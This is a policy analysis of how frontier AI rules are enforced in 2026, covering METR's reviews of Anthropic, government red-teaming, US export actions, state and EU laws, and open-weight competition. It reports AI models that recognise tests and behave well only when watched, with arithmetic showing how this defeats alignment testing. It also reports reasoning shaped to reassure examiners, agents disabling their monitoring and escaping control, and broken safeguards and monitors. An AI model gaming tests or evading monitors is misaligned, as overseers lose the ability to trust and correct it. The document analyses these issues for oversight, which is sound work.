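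Anthropic would combine task tests with measures of whether a model can evade monitoring and how much of the development work AI does. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports Anthropic's own figures on AI's share of research, the oversight of the company's agents and its use of computing power. These figures are closer than any test score to what the proposed waiting period is meant to control. But outsiders cannot calculate them, and a company could understate AI's share by having a person approve each step.

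A combination of the three measures is harder to cheat than any one alone. If a company moves its effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning, its model should improve on task tests, and if it submits a weakened model, its computing log will not match the model's results.

### An examination from access to verdict

METR examined GPT-5 in the weeks before its release, and OpenAI had the right to approve the report before publication. METR's later examination of Claude Opus 4.6 is better documented, although that model was already on sale. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) assesses Anthropic's claim that the model posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

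1. On 6 March 2026 Anthropic gave a small team at METR a non-public document with some of its evidence, and opened a shared chat channel for questions.
2. On 25 March METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements, followed on 14 April by a draft of the whole review.
3. On 27 April METR sent two finished versions. One allowed for corrections that it expected Anthropic to make.
4. Anthropic checked the reviews for confidential material and removed nothing. METR published on 8 May, nine weeks after it began.

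Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff to assess the autonomy of Opus 4.6, because the model had already reached the top of most of the company's autonomy tests. The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was a chance of less than 50%, so even if all 16 had chosen it, they could have believed the chance was 49%. Five people at first gave higher answers. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that nobody thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly said so. METR learned this from its correspondence with the company.

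METR agreed that the risk was very low but judged Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show it. METR based its own conclusion partly on its earlier tests and partly on the fact that the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. An enforcer deciding before release would not have had the evidence from public use, so it would have had to reject the application, ask for more tests or accept a case it considered weak.

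METR's verdict also had no direct effect, because Anthropic decided whether to sell the model. Under the agreement, Anthropic could also have vetoed the review. The examiners worked mostly from documents and answers that Anthropic supplied. They found faults that way, but a dishonest company might not have given them the correspondence that exposed the error.

### Trying to break the safeguards

An examiner can test a safeguard by attacking it. METR reported that in March 2026 one of its employees spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new vulnerabilities.

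In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. By combining the flaws with another technique, its staff could take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK government's AI Security Institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse.

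Companies have good reason to cooperate with this kind of testing, since they want to find such flaws before criminals do. The testing is less useful for deciding whether a safeguard passes. A safeguard has failed if examiners break through it, but if they don't, the result shows only that those examiners could not do it in the time they had, and an attacker may have longer. A rule could require a minimum number of days and a standard level of access, so that companies could not pass by giving examiners less time or access.

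### Models that recognise a test

Examiners must also consider whether a model behaves differently when it suspects a test. According to METR's summary of a study from November 2026, researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests, which look for bad behaviour, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap.

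A model that notices it is being tested may still behave as it would in ordinary use, so its results may be accurate. But an examiner cannot assume that the model's behavior is the same in both settings.

Suppose a model would do something forbidden in one of every ten real situations. If it never suspected a test, its chance of getting through 100 tests without a violation would be less than one in 30,000. If it suspected 96% of the tests and behaved well in those, its chance of passing all 100 would be 67%. A thousand such tests would usually reveal a violation, but only if the 4% it didn't suspect looked as real as ordinary work.

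Passing an alignment test has become weaker evidence in a model's favour, though failing one is still strong evidence against it. A law that lets a company release any model that passes would therefore rely on the less trustworthy result. It would also reward developers for models that are good at recognising tests, even if nobody deliberately trained them to do so.

Reading a model's written reasoning can reveal its suspicions, but this method is fragile too. In METR's experiments, four models were given a small amount of extra training in following instructions about their reasoning. On unfamiliar tasks, their success rate at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. That rate is still low, but a developer under pressure could train a model, intentionally or not, to reason in a way that reassures examiners.

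Examiners can make their tests more realistic or review records of what a model did during real work. Reviewing records is harder for a model to recognise as a test, but it requires someone inside the company.

### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators can examine a model during training and while the developer's own staff use it. A test at release comes too late to prevent harm from internal use, and it never happens if the company doesn't release the model. Evaluators who stay can also notice if a working safeguard is later switched off.

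Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October. According to EconoTimes, they can see about as much through the company's internal tools as the staff who assess risk for Anthropic itself. METR previously had much less access.

| METR's work | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| Early pilots with GPT-4 and Claude | Too little for a proper evaluation | None |
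| Review of the Opus 4.6 report, spring 2026 | Some non-public documents, and answers to questions | Anthropic could veto the review |
| Embedded team at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Internal tools, offices and equipment | No veto, but Anthropic can redact some material |

*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says of the early pilots that nobody should regard them as audits.

Donations fund METR, although AI companies have given it free access to their models. This is better than taking a fee from the company it is examining. But an evaluator that needs access for its research could still lose it by offending a developer.

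Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, that it has too few people, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

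METR was willing to call Anthropic's evidence inadequate, which counts against the suggestion that METR is too friendly to criticise the company. The evaluators' lack of authority is a stronger objection, because Anthropic could send them home just when they have found something serious. A law could prevent that and set standards of independence like those for accountants. Six people also cannot follow every experiment at a frontier developer, so a determined company could probably hide a project from them.

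The first major report from inside Anthropic shows how little of what inspectors find reaches the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it redacted confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to state that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers could not judge whether METR had chosen the right one.

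The reason for the redactions is legitimate, since publishing a better training method would accelerate the race. But rivals are the ones who most need the evidence to believe that Anthropic is holding back, and METR cannot tell them privately. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) explains that only the researchers directly involved know the details of an unreleased model, and that they refer to it by a codename.

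A government agency could read the full report in confidence and tell other developers only whether the company had complied. Under the current arrangement, Anthropic decides whether a passage falls into a category it may redact. It aims to have a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support the funding, access and independence of embedded evaluators.

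## How governments have enforced AI rules, and how neutrally

A developer that opens its laboratories to a government agency needs to believe that the agency will treat rival developers the same way. In 2026, US officials began to intervene in the release of frontier models, so developers now have some evidence of how evenly the government treats them. Officials improvised most of their decisions, and the harshest was against Anthropic, which was already fighting the same administration in court.

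### Testing by agreement

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the US government's main AI tester. On 5 May it announced agreements to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and it had renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed so that testers could see what the underlying model could do.

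The agreements seem fairly even-handed among the companies that signed, though Meta was not named in the announcement. But signing was voluntary, and the announcement sets no standard that a model must meet before release.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a powerful model before sharing it with other partners. A rejected draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump had called off a May signing ceremony because he feared losing America's lead over China, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*.

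The order that Trump signed, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance. Some officials had earlier compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves new medicines, according to Tech Policy Press. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified test of their hacking ability. The order gives companies no new right to challenge the government in court.

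Developers could train their models to pass the tests if they knew the questions, so there is good reason to keep those secret. Keeping the threshold secret is harder to justify, because a company can't argue that it falls below a threshold it doesn't know. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told O'Brien that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the process against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic, though under a different law.

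### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners who defend computer networks. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, could use either model. The company had less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo. It couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone.

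Officials acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but it also sells its own AI models. An administration official told Axios that the government had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Trump's adviser David Sacks described the technique as making a cyber weapon usable and accused Anthropic of putting its product ahead of safety (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026).

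Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that Lutnick's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software flaws. It also reported that every model it tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the one attack demonstration that the Amazon researchers had obtained.

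Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government could easily have repeated the test. If Anthropic is right, the Commerce Department suspended one company's product for something that competitors' products also did. The government could reply that a gap in a stronger model's safeguards is more worrying, because the next attacker may use it to get something worse. Lutnick did not make that argument in his letter, so neither Anthropic nor its rivals could learn what kind of gap would lead to a suspension.

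The legal basis was also questionable. Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a single company that it needs an export licence. Just Security reports that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. But Lutnick's letter was the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

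Three days after the order, before Bloomberg had published the letter, the law professor Rozenshtein thought the government plausibly had the authority to issue it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, written after the letter was published, is more sceptical. Lutnick had cited a rule about military-intelligence users from countries such as Russia and China, but the order covered foreigners from every country. Someone who types a question and reads the answer also receives none of the model's code or weights, so it is doubtful that Anthropic exports anything to them. A lawsuit filed on 23 June makes a similar argument. The government dropped the controls a week later, which may leave a court little to decide.

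Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). He said the government had made its own assessment of the risk, but it has not published one.

The department let a list of named organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a filter that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to its most advanced models, and staff and computing power for testing. These safety measures are useful, but a secret order with no published conditions is a poor way to get them, because a company losing sales every day has reason to offer officials whatever they ask for, whether or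 not it makes anyone safer.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February and barred it from selling to the government. Anthropic had objected to the use of Claude for domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Piracy Monitor's *US framework finalized, for testing AI platforms’ ability to run cyber attacks*. Rozenshtein calls the label legally dubious, and Anthropic was still fighting it in court when Lutnick's letter arrived. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out.

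Hegseth didn't issue the order, so his pleasure at it is weak evidence of Lutnick's motives. Revenge also seems less likely because the government restricted OpenAI too two weeks later, lifted the controls fairly quickly, and invited Anthropic to help shape the testing framework in August. But Rozenshtein notes reports that officials had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable hacking abilities.

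Competitors could not tell whether the order was a security decision or a punishment. If government enforcement is supposed to replace trust between developers, that uncertainty is nearly as damaging as proven bias. A developer might reasonably conclude that it should stay on good terms with the administration, even though doing so has little to do with the safety of its models.

### GPT-5.6 and its approved customers

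In late June, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. A source told Axios that the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). OpenAI agreed and opened a limited preview on 26 June. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent officials the names of customers and the officials gave feedback.

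The model came in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna, at different prices. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* describes these tiers as a commercial choice as much as a technical one, so the government was mainly responsible for the customer list and the delay. After more tests at the Commerce Department's centre, OpenAI released all three sizes on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

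Nobody cited a law that required any of this. A White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). But Lutnick had wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, and OpenAI had more reason to comply because officials had just switched off a rival's product. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary path.

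Both companies kept their strongest models off the general market for two or three weeks because of the models' hacking ability. But OpenAI had warning and could keep serving some customers, while Anthropic lost two products within hours of the letter, three days after launching them. Anthropic was partly responsible for the difference, because it refused a request to hold back and OpenAI accepted one. With published rules, both companies would have known in advance what a refusal would lead to.

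OpenAI did not like the arrangement either, and said this kind of government access process should not become the "long-term default". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the result an informal licensing regime "with no consistent rules".

### A framework known only to some companies

On 4 August the White House showed several AI companies the framework that the June order had called for, but decided not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected that "secret, voluntary rules" were no way to regulate such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

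Most of what is known about Washington's unpublished AI framework comes from leaks. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed models that are "state-of-the-art" and a risk to national security, but that a person familiar with the briefing thought neither term was clearly defined. Open-weight models appear to be exempt. Their developers disagree about whether this helps them, since they avoid the review but may lose customers to models that seem to have government approval.

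According to leaked details, a developer's own employees would have only limited access to a model during a review of up to 30 days. That would resemble the waiting period Amodei later proposed, but it would apply only to companies that volunteer. Officials also want to review models as close to launch as possible, when a developer may already have used them internally for months.

Officials published no criteria for any of the five federal actions.

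| Federal action in 2026 | Legal basis | Whom it affected |
|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May | Voluntary agreements | The developers that signed |
| Order on frontier models, June | Presidential order that authorises no licensing | Developers that volunteer, with coverage at the discretion of the NSA's director |
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export control law, on a disputed reading | Anthropic only |
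| Limited release of GPT-5.6, June and July | A request | OpenAI only |
| Testing framework, August | The June order | Developers of closed models that volunteer |

### Rules fixed in advance

California, New York and the European Union have written rules that apply to every developer above a stated size. California's SB 53 was the first US law on frontier developers, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents.

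| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Training computation | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^25 for the strictest duties |
| Annual revenue | Above $500 million for the main duties | Above $500 million | No minimum |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code of practice |
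| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, goes further than the other two state laws by requiring yearly independent audits from 2028. The audits address a weakness of SB 53, under which a company writes its own framework and the state learns of a breach mainly from the company.

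The EU's code of practice gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has the same legal duties and has to show in some other way that it meets them. This gives the Act an advantage over the White House commitments and the Accord, which never applied to companies that stayed out.

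The EU rules formally treat all companies equally, but most of those that meet the threshold are American or Chinese. European officials may find it easier to be strict with them than with Mistral, which is French. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August, so it is too early to judge how it will use that power.

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken California's SB 53 with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied it (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, so the group could do little more than complain in public.

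State rules may not last. In June, members of both parties in Congress circulated a draft law that would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to Pillsbury. The Justice Department had also intervened in a lawsuit that xAI brought against a Colorado law on discrimination by algorithms. A developer deciding whether to invest in compliance, or predicting whether its rivals will, has to allow for the chance that a state rule disappears.

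### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, which he called "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). His complaint relies on public nuisance law and the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, rather than on SB 53. Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 operations left the break-in outside the rules, which may help explain Bonta's choice.

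Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Bonta's allegation in the complaint that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. If the allegation is true, rivals and customers didn't know about roughly two thirds of the incidents. A large part of an enforcer's role is to find out things that journalists and competitors can't, which a state can do because it has the power to demand documents.

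OpenAI replied that Bonta was singling it out for a problem that every major developer has identified, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. The complaint has some merit, since Anthropic, Meta and Google have also admitted that their models entered other organisations' systems during tests. But the attack on Hugging Face was much larger than the others, and a prosecutor with limited staff has to choose which case to bring first. The suit also seems less partisan than many. Bonta is a Democrat, but the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that Dave Sunday, a Republican, joined a coalition of 15 states that pressed the company over the same incident. Bonta's response to the next serious incident at another developer will be a better test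 of his neutrality.

The case might discourage honesty, because Bonta cites OpenAI's own October report that its internal agents could disable their monitoring. Other companies may decide to publish less. Requiring every developer to report such findings would remove that temptation, because withholding them would also be a violation.

OpenAI has protections in California that Anthropic lacked in June. The allegations are public, a judge will hear both sides, and the loser can appeal. But the case took almost four months to file and could take years to finish. A regulator that suspects a model is dangerous has to be able to act faster.

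### Whether the fines are large enough

A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that SB 53's main duties cover. OpenAI and Anthropic take in tens of billions of dollars a year, and a company with revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. OpenAI's August investigation probably used several million dollars' worth of computing power, so obeying a safety rule can easily be more expensive than breaking it once. The EU could fine a company with revenue of $50 billion $1.5 billion, which is enough for shareholders to notice but still small compared with a prize worth hundreds of billions.

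The penalty in Bonta's suit depends on how the court counts violations. He asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and its for-profit company. The total would be $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the practices and change how it operates. An order about testing would probably affect OpenAI's conduct more than any likely fine.

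The federal record supports the view that a block is much more forceful than a fine. Anthropic switched off its best models within hours of a letter whose legality was doubtful.

### Rules that favour large companies

Sacks has long argued that licensing would hand the industry to its biggest companies, and he got it ruled out in the June order. His main point is that fixed costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If a developer needs $5 million a year for safety auditors, lawyers and reports, that is 0.01% of revenue for a company earning $50 billion, 1% at $500 million and 10% at $50 million. A large company might cynically support such a rule because it would hurt smaller competitors far more.

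Legislators can answer this objection simply by exempting small companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply their main duties only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so nobody in the example would pay the 10%. SB 27 would likewise cover only the biggest spenders. These thresholds resolve most of the objection about cost, but not the problem of rules that require an approved safety record or a relationship with regulators, which an established company has and a new one lacks.

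Revenue thresholds also leave a gap, because a model's danger does not depend on its owner's revenue. Haiku 4.5's success at the Amazon researchers' task shows that a small model can share an ability with a frontier model, but that ability was routine, so the example doesn't show that small models are dangerous in general. As training gets more efficient, though, companies below the threshold will build models with capabilities that now worry regulators. It would be fairer to base the duty to test on what a model can do, and to have the government pay for small developers' tests.

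Avoiding a licence has not prevented regulatory capture. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials presented the August framework, though Forlini says various smaller companies attended meetings that day. When officials write no public rules, access to officials becomes more valuable, and large companies can get more of it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that the administration is creating a more arbitrary system than the Biden administration did. Sacks's warning applies at least as well to private arrangements as to a published licensing system with a right of appeal.

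### Whom the public trusts

Surveys suggest that Americans have about as little faith in the government as in AI companies. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey, 62% of US adults had not too much or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had not too much or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. The gap is too small to show that people trust one more than the other. More people worried that regulation would not go far enough (58%) than that it would go too far.

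In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Among Americans, 44% did and 47% did not. Republicans, whose party held the White House, were more trusting than Democrats, at 54% against 36%. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and Pew asked about AI in general, which for most people probably means jobs, privacy and false information rather than frontier training runs. The partisan gap still suggests that many people's trust depends on who is in office rather than on the institution, so an enforcer that answers directly to the president would lose the confidence of a large part of the public each time the presidency changed party.

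### What would make an enforcer neutral

Publishing the criteria would help most. An agency can keep its hacking tasks secret while announcing which abilities it measures, what score makes a model "covered" and what a developer must show before release. If Anthropic had known in June what counted as a serious enough gap in its safeguards, it could have fixed the problem or challenged the finding. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a common scale for rating such gaps, based on how much ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works for, how much effort it takes and how easy it is to find. A government could adopt a similar scale if it also consults companies that did not help write the original.

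Regulators can easily check whether they are applying a rule equally. When an agency finds a dangerous behaviour in one model, it can run the same test on rivals' models within days and publish which ones failed. The Commerce Department already has testing agreements with most of the companies it would need to test. It could then restrict every model that failed or explain why one deserved different treatment. Testing rivals' models would also protect against a company that reports a competitor's flaw without disclosing the same flaw in its own model.

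Appeals are harder to reconcile with speed. A developer that waits a year for a court ruling has effectively lost, because its model will be out of date. A law could let the agency block a model immediately, but have the block lapse after, say, 14 days unless the agency gave a judge written reasons. Secret evidence could go to the judge and to company lawyers with security clearance. Fable 5 was unavailable for 19 days, so even a 14-day limit would have required the government to give its reasons.

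The regulator needs to be independent because officials will always have other business with these companies. The Pentagon buys their models, and the White House wants their investment and their help against China. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-sponsors the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question the agency's work. Moving the job out of the intelligence services would help, but it would not guarantee independence, since Lutnick's letter came from the Commerce Department, which is also civilian. The agency's head would also need a fixed term, and its budget should not depend on the companies it inspects.

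Developers need to be able to predict an agency's decisions from the rules, and to see that a rival in the same position would get the same treatment. They don't need perfect neutrality, which no agency will achieve. California's suit meets these two needs better than Lutnick's letter did, although it is much slower and its fines may be too small to change anyone's plans.

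## Foreign developers and open-weight models outside national rules

California can sue OpenAI and the Commerce Department can restrict Anthropic's models, but neither has authority over Moonshot AI in Beijing. Rules in one country slow the companies that obey them and leave foreign rivals free to catch up. If those rivals are less careful, the rules may shift the most dangerous work to them. This is the strongest objection to national common rules, because lawmakers can't fix the problem with better drafting. It is also Bessent's reason for saying America can't pause.

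A developer can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, or stop them from removing its safeguards. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking and biology tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If open-weight models are several months behind closed ones, restricting the closed ones still gives defenders time to repair software, although Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argued that open-weight models had made it pointless to debate such restrictions. But some repairs now create new risks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes how GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update.

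Some open-weight developers are American, and a national rule can require them to test a model before they publish it. The rule has little further effect once the weights are public.

### How far behind the rivals are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted how many days after closed models open-weight models reached the same scores on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

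Most other estimates are longer. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared models on hacking tasks and found that the gap, which was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, had since narrowed.

| Estimate | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability, best open-weight model on one day | 93 days |
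| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, average since January | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Timing explains some of the spread. The gap drops when a strong open-weight model comes out, then grows by a day every day until the next one, so measuring it on a single date can make open-weight models look closer or further behind than they usually are. Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index when it came out in October, and that only one closed model scored higher, with 58.

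The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used 17 benchmarks and found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months behind on those with private ones. Developers can train models on public questions, intentionally or not.

Raschka's estimate of three months is therefore probably near the low end. All of these estimates also leave out internal models. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored well above anything the company sells, so the real American lead may be longer, though Chinese developers presumably have unreleased models too.

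### What a wait would do to the lead

If every American developer stopped all work for 60 or 90 days, the range Amodei proposed for his waiting period, their lead would shrink by the same number of days, assuming foreign developers kept advancing at the pace the leaders had set.

| Lead before the stop | Left after 60 days | Left after 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 93 days | 33 days | 3 days |
| 4 months | 62 days | 32 days |
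| 6.5 months | 138 days | 108 days |

By Raschka's estimate, a 60-day stop would use up about two thirds of the lead, and a 90-day stop nearly all of it. If the gap in hacking ability is what matters, more than half of that gap would remain even after 90 days.

A single wait would cause at most these losses, because Amodei's rule would still let researchers work with older models. Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining set it back only days, because its research continued.

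The waits would repeat with each new model, however. Lifland estimated that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by two weeks. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, waits of 60 to 90 days would delay it by two or three months in total, about as long as Raschka's whole lead. This arithmetic is crude, but it suggests that supporters of the rule should not assume the delay would be negligible.

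Followers may also slow down when leaders do. In September, three US security agencies said that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai had been "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the answers of stronger ones, since at least late 2024. China rejected the accusation, the Associated Press (2026) reported. If half of a follower's speed came from copying a leader, and that copying ended when the leader stopped, a 90-day stop would shorten the leader's lead by only 45 days.

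Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how much their models owe to distillation. 佘 (2026) points out in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved its model after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. Moonshot credits original designs, but it would have reason to say so even if it had copied. The proposed rules could help a company that does copy. California's SB 27 would let a developer sell a new model during the waiting period before the developer may use it for research, so a foreign rival could train on the model's answers during that time.

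### Slowing the followers

Supporters of common rules reply that governments can slow the followers too, mainly by denying them chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant factor America could control. Chinese executives have said much the same. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the bans on chip shipments, according to CSIS's *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*. He also said the restrictions forced Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same results.

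In June, however, Feith (2026) told senators that smuggling and loopholes had apparently let vast quantities of advanced American technology past the controls. Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict this remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Tang's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia and some other countries now have to identify their end users. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries need additional licences.

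More efficient training weakens chip controls, just as it weakens domestic limits on computing power. If about 25,000 processors are enough to train a strong model, even a modest number of chips getting past the controls matters. The controls probably do more to limit how many experiments a company can run and how many customers it can serve than to prevent it from training a strong model, and both limits affect how fast it progresses.

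Governments can also make foreign developers meet the same requirements before they sell their models. The EU does this, and the ozone treaty did the same with trade in banned chemicals. Moonshot would risk losing foreign sales, since it sells access to Kimi K3.1 Pro in dollars at the same price as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol. A developer that gives its weights away and earns its money in China would lose much less. Regulators could stop cloud companies from hosting its model, but they would struggle to stop people from downloading it.

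The remaining reply is that America can give up some of its lead for safety. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing need not sacrifice that lead. But the lead is three to seven months, shorter than the extra year or two he hoped to gain, so a slowdown that long depends on Chinese developers slowing as well, either by agreement or because they lack chips.

### How the pressure looks from Beijing

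Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while maintaining export controls, but the controls make coordination harder. In an assurance game, China would slow down only if it believed that America wanted both sides to be careful. Anthropic has published a paper urging policymakers to tighten chip controls so that democracies can establish a "commanding lead" by 2028. A Chinese official who read it could reasonably suspect that a joint slowdown was meant to preserve that lead.

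The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes the export controls partly to a belief that whoever builds human-level AI first wins everything. Asia Times reported in July that Chinese commentators have argued more curbs would backfire. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, warns that strategic competition may overshadow talks on shared risks. The remote-access rule came out three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

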